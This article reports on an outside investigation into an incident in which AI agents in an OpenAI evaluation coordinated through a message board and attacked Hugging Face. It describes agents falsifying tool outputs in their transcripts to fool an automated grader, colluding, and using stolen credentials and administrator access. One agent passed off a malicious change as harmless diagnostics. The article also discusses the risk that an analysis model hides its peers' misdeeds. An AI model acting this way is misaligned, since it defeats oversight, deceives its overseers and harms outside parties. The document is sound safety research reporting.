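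The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the hacking test had encouraged the misbehavior.

### The size of the task

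The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages among the entries and estimate that several thousand more remained unsorted.

METR says the transcripts are often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read each one and more than 150 working years to read them all.

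Software also needed a lot of capacity to read that much. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later 400 million. At 5 million tokens per transcript, one pass through all 1,300 would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators made twelve passes, which would have taken about 32 hours at the first limit, most of a two-day visit.

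OpenAI gave the investigators free computing credits, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI's own analysis was probably much larger. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) reports an estimate by Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, that OpenAI used over three million GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) to analyze transcripts. At an assumed $2 an hour, three million GPU-hours would cost $6 million.

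The transcripts contain a lot of hacking, so the filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from assisting with cyberattacks interfered with the analysis. OpenAI gave the investigators access to the model without the filters, which METR calls crucial. Without the developer's cooperation, an outside team might have had to leave many of the most important passages unread.

### How the analysis worked

The work had five main parts:

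1. **Select transcripts.** OpenAI first chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. For the last visit it used a simpler rule and searched the test's transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the board's location followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.
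2. **Search for each behavior.** GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript twelve times, looking for a different behavior each time, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. **Follow up.** For each behavior, an analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to the surrounding text, and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript. It then wrote a report with its conclusions and the best examples.
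4. **Connect the agents.** The software matched messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, so the investigators could follow an assignment from one agent to the next.
5. **Check by hand.** The investigators read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts, mostly parts that an analysis agent had pointed out.

The last step was hard because agents wrote to each other in a compressed style. For example, the first message on the board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it wanted help because the bug it had been told to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. A person could hardly have guessed this without that agent's transcript.

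The investigators also had to work out when things happened, since the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. With help from analysis agents, they looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overrepresents stretches where agents saw a clock often, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. The investigators couldn't check most of the analysis agents' judgments this way, because they had no known answers to compare them with.

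### How the investigators found out what was missing

The message board let the investigators check whether any transcripts were missing. Every message had an author, so they could pick messages at random and look for each author's transcript.

In early August, an analysis agent checked 100 random messages against the 285 transcripts that the investigators had at the time. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back to work with a fuller set.

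The early test also showed that the analysis agent had missed half of the authors it could have found. For the next test, the investigators told it to search exhaustively and to try other methods if the first one failed. They drew another 100 messages, this time from the full week and on any subject. For 93 of them, the agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more, it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message.

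METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. These claims are slightly stronger than a sample of 100 supports. At 95% confidence, the 99 authors traced imply that these agents wrote at least 94.6% of the messages, and the 93 actions found imply that the transcripts contain between 86% and 97% of the activity. Both estimates also assume that the analysis agent named the right authors.

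The check covers only messages on the main board. Agents also passed information through other parts of the same software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the store, and the investigators' searches suggest that agents passed little information outside the store. A random sample of messages also gives little weight to each agent that wrote only a few. One percent of 63,000 messages is 630, which could come from a single agent that wrote many messages or from hundreds that wrote a few each.

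Most audits don't have a second record like this to compare with the transcripts. Without the agents' shared list of messages, the investigators would have had no easy way to learn that their first 285 transcripts covered less than a third of the activity.

The fuller set of transcripts changed the investigators' account of the incident. According to Greenblatt, they did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, that one agent had assigned work to many others, or how the agents had divided up their projects. They did not understand many of these points decently until the last day of that visit. Before that, they had thought the coordinating agent's name, which began with PHASEONE, referred to a phase of a project. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed much of what happened.

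### What the analysis agents got wrong

One AI agent preparing a chart for an early draft left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The searches for particular behaviors also missed things. An early search for deception did not detect that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The investigators discovered this while following up on that search's results. They then searched specifically for tampering and found 96 affected transcripts, but this search missed others, including that of the agent that had started the board. METR suggests that the falsification was too complex for the model to follow, since much of it happened in background processes.

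Results also depended on how strictly the model applied a definition. The tampering search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%. In a search for agents that considered alerting a person to the misbehavior, the model flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were real. People could easily check all ten, but they couldn't do the same for a search that returned thousands.

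The analysis agents often described the agents they were reading about too charitably. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the summary, it said the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR warns that its examples may therefore make the agents look less deceptive, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

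The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators had time to read, and often did not highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 33 hours to read a thousand pages, almost a quarter of the roughly 144 working hours the investigators had between them. The investigators say they did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve final searches, those on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

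METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better instructions reduced some of them during the investigation.

The errors affect some findings more than others. The estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board rests largely on a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The estimate that about 700 joined the attack depends on a model's judgment and on a broad definition of joining, which includes looking for Hugging Face passwords online. The findings about motives are weaker still. An analysis agent labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, and concluded that 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

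### Relying on a model that took part

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Agents running on Sol cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators then used Sol to report on that cooperation.

METR can't rule out that Sol lied to the investigators or deliberately misled them. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. METR also notes that reading the transcripts could have made the idea of colluding with other agents more prominent to the model. Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, describes the simplest form of the risk, in which a model searches the transcripts of its "cousins" for misdeeds and falsely reports that it found nothing.

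Sol reported that hundreds of agents took part in a serious attack, and it reported many passages in which they acknowledged breaking the rules. So if it protected other agents, it could have done so only by softening details or leaving some cases out. Spot checks would catch some of the softening, because a person can compare a summary with the passage it cites. They are much worse at catching omissions, because the investigators mostly checked passages that the analysis agents had chosen. The investigators also read some random passages, but these were only a tiny part of the record.

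Findings that agents rarely did something deserve the most caution, because a model inclined to protect other agents would report the same thing even if it were false. For example, one analysis agent concluded that the agents almost never thought about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. That conclusion does match what OpenAI's researchers told the investigators. OpenAI's monitoring systems for severe deception had also found nothing notable in the transcripts they had covered so far.

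If another company's model had also read the transcripts, a coordinated omission would have been less likely, but OpenAI would have had to show its own model's private reasoning to a competitor's model. Planting known misconduct in some of the transcripts would have been easier, but a model deliberately protecting other agents might have recognized the planted cases and reported only those.

### Whether the record was reliable

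The transcripts can mislead reviewers, as can the model that reads them. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents had falsified the record of some tool calls, so a reader would see results that the real commands had not produced.

The agents did this because they expected a model to read their transcripts and check that they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI wasn't using such a grader. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. The investigators also searched for agents that planned to falsify their chain of thought and found none, even though a grader with the full transcript would have seen that reasoning too.

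All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, easily recognized tests. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents also had to prepare each falsification with actions that remained visible in the transcript. The investigators looked for subtler or larger cases and found none. They reason that agents are unlikely to have gone straight from crude tests to falsification that left no trace, so a search should have found some cases in between. The argument is plausible, but the search relied on the same model that had already missed some of the crude tests.

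OpenAI said that none of the tampering it saw had changed the logs. This is consistent with METR's findings only if OpenAI meant existing log entries. Many agents aimed to edit those entries, but the investigators found none that succeeded. A monitor reading any of the 96 transcripts would still have seen some false results.

The transcripts had more missing material than false material. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the software had reset the agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the recent part of its transcript. One agent later found its own messages on the board and did not remember sending them. METR estimates that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended too early, which is one reason the investigators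 did not establish what final answers many agents submitted.

Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by then they had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages before July 14, but none succeeded. The investigators consider later changes unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them.

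These problems don't undermine the main account, because hundreds of transcripts and thousands of messages support it, and Hugging Face kept its own records of the attack. They matter more for claims about exactly what a single agent did, which a reviewer needs to check against a record that the agent can't write to, such as network logs. The investigators had no direct access to such data from OpenAI's systems and had to request it.

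### Speed and understanding

METR says AI helped the investigators understand the incident dramatically faster, and that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in six days. The reading times above support this. But METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the analysis agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often left out key details. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but each could fit only a tiny fraction of the transcripts into its context window, and it might struggle to get useful analysis from sub-agents that read the rest.

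Greenblatt also believes that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than models are getting better at helping investigators. One investigation can't establish a trend, and nobody has measured how well newer models would do on the same transcripts. He worries in particular that later incidents may be harder to investigate than this one. The agents in this case reasoned in ordinary language, were not much more capable than people, and worked on a smaller scale than he expects in the future. The investigators also had no strong reason to think their own analysis agents would sabotage the work.

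Sloan objects that when a model reads documents to answer your questions, you miss the new questions you would get from reading them yourself. The search for tampering partly supports him. Nobody had asked at the start whether agents had managed to falsify their own transcripts, and it did not come up in the first search for deception. But the investigators arrived at the question by following up on what their analysis agents had found, so the models' answers did lead to new questions once people examined them. The investigators also had an agent search the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some useful examples of conflict between agents.

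The time people spend with the material therefore still matters, even when models do most of the reading. Faster models would not have helped much with the searches whose results nobody had time to study.

### The limits on the investigation

Other critics have focused on what OpenAI let the investigators examine. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* called the investigation "scoped to fail". It objected that the investigators saw about a thousand of the many thousands of transcripts, covering one week of an episode that lasted months, and received much of the data in the last two days.

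The complaint about the number of transcripts is the weakest of these, because the message check indicates that the investigators had transcripts from nearly all the agents that wrote on the main board. They did not study how the tens of thousands of other agents in the evaluation behaved, but their questions were about the attack. The complaint about dates is stronger, because the investigation officially covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts began on July 7 or later. The investigators saw only one from before the break, so they could not trace how the behavior had developed since May.

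They also could not examine later events. Platformer points out that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and July 19. This may have been more dangerous for OpenAI than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has published little about it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* also describes the outside investigation as covering only a small part of the episode.

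OpenAI also had some control over what the investigators published. It could remove any non-public information, and it let them quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

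METR's investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different. This pressure will persist as long as developers can choose whether to let investigators in.

### What METR wants from future investigations

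The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a full investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access the investigators got.

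| Access METR asks for | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which they used for analysis |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Use models to search the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was outside the scope |
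| Remove parts of the training data and see how behavior changes | None |

The lack of access to the research model is a serious gap, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read the reasons the agents had written down, but they could not change the task and see whether the agents would behave differently. They therefore could not test whether the agents would have stopped short of a more harmful act, or whether a solvable task would have prevented the attack.

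Searching the training data would instead help determine whether OpenAI had rewarded similar behavior before. OpenAI's own review found that the company sometimes had, but no outsider has checked this finding.

The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to publish basic facts sooner. Even with that much time, people could not replace the analysis agents. Three investigators working full time for six weeks would have 720 hours in total, less than they would need to read three transcripts of 5 million tokens each. The extra time would be more useful for checking the models' findings, reading random passages the models did not select, and studying the results the investigators had to leave unread in August.
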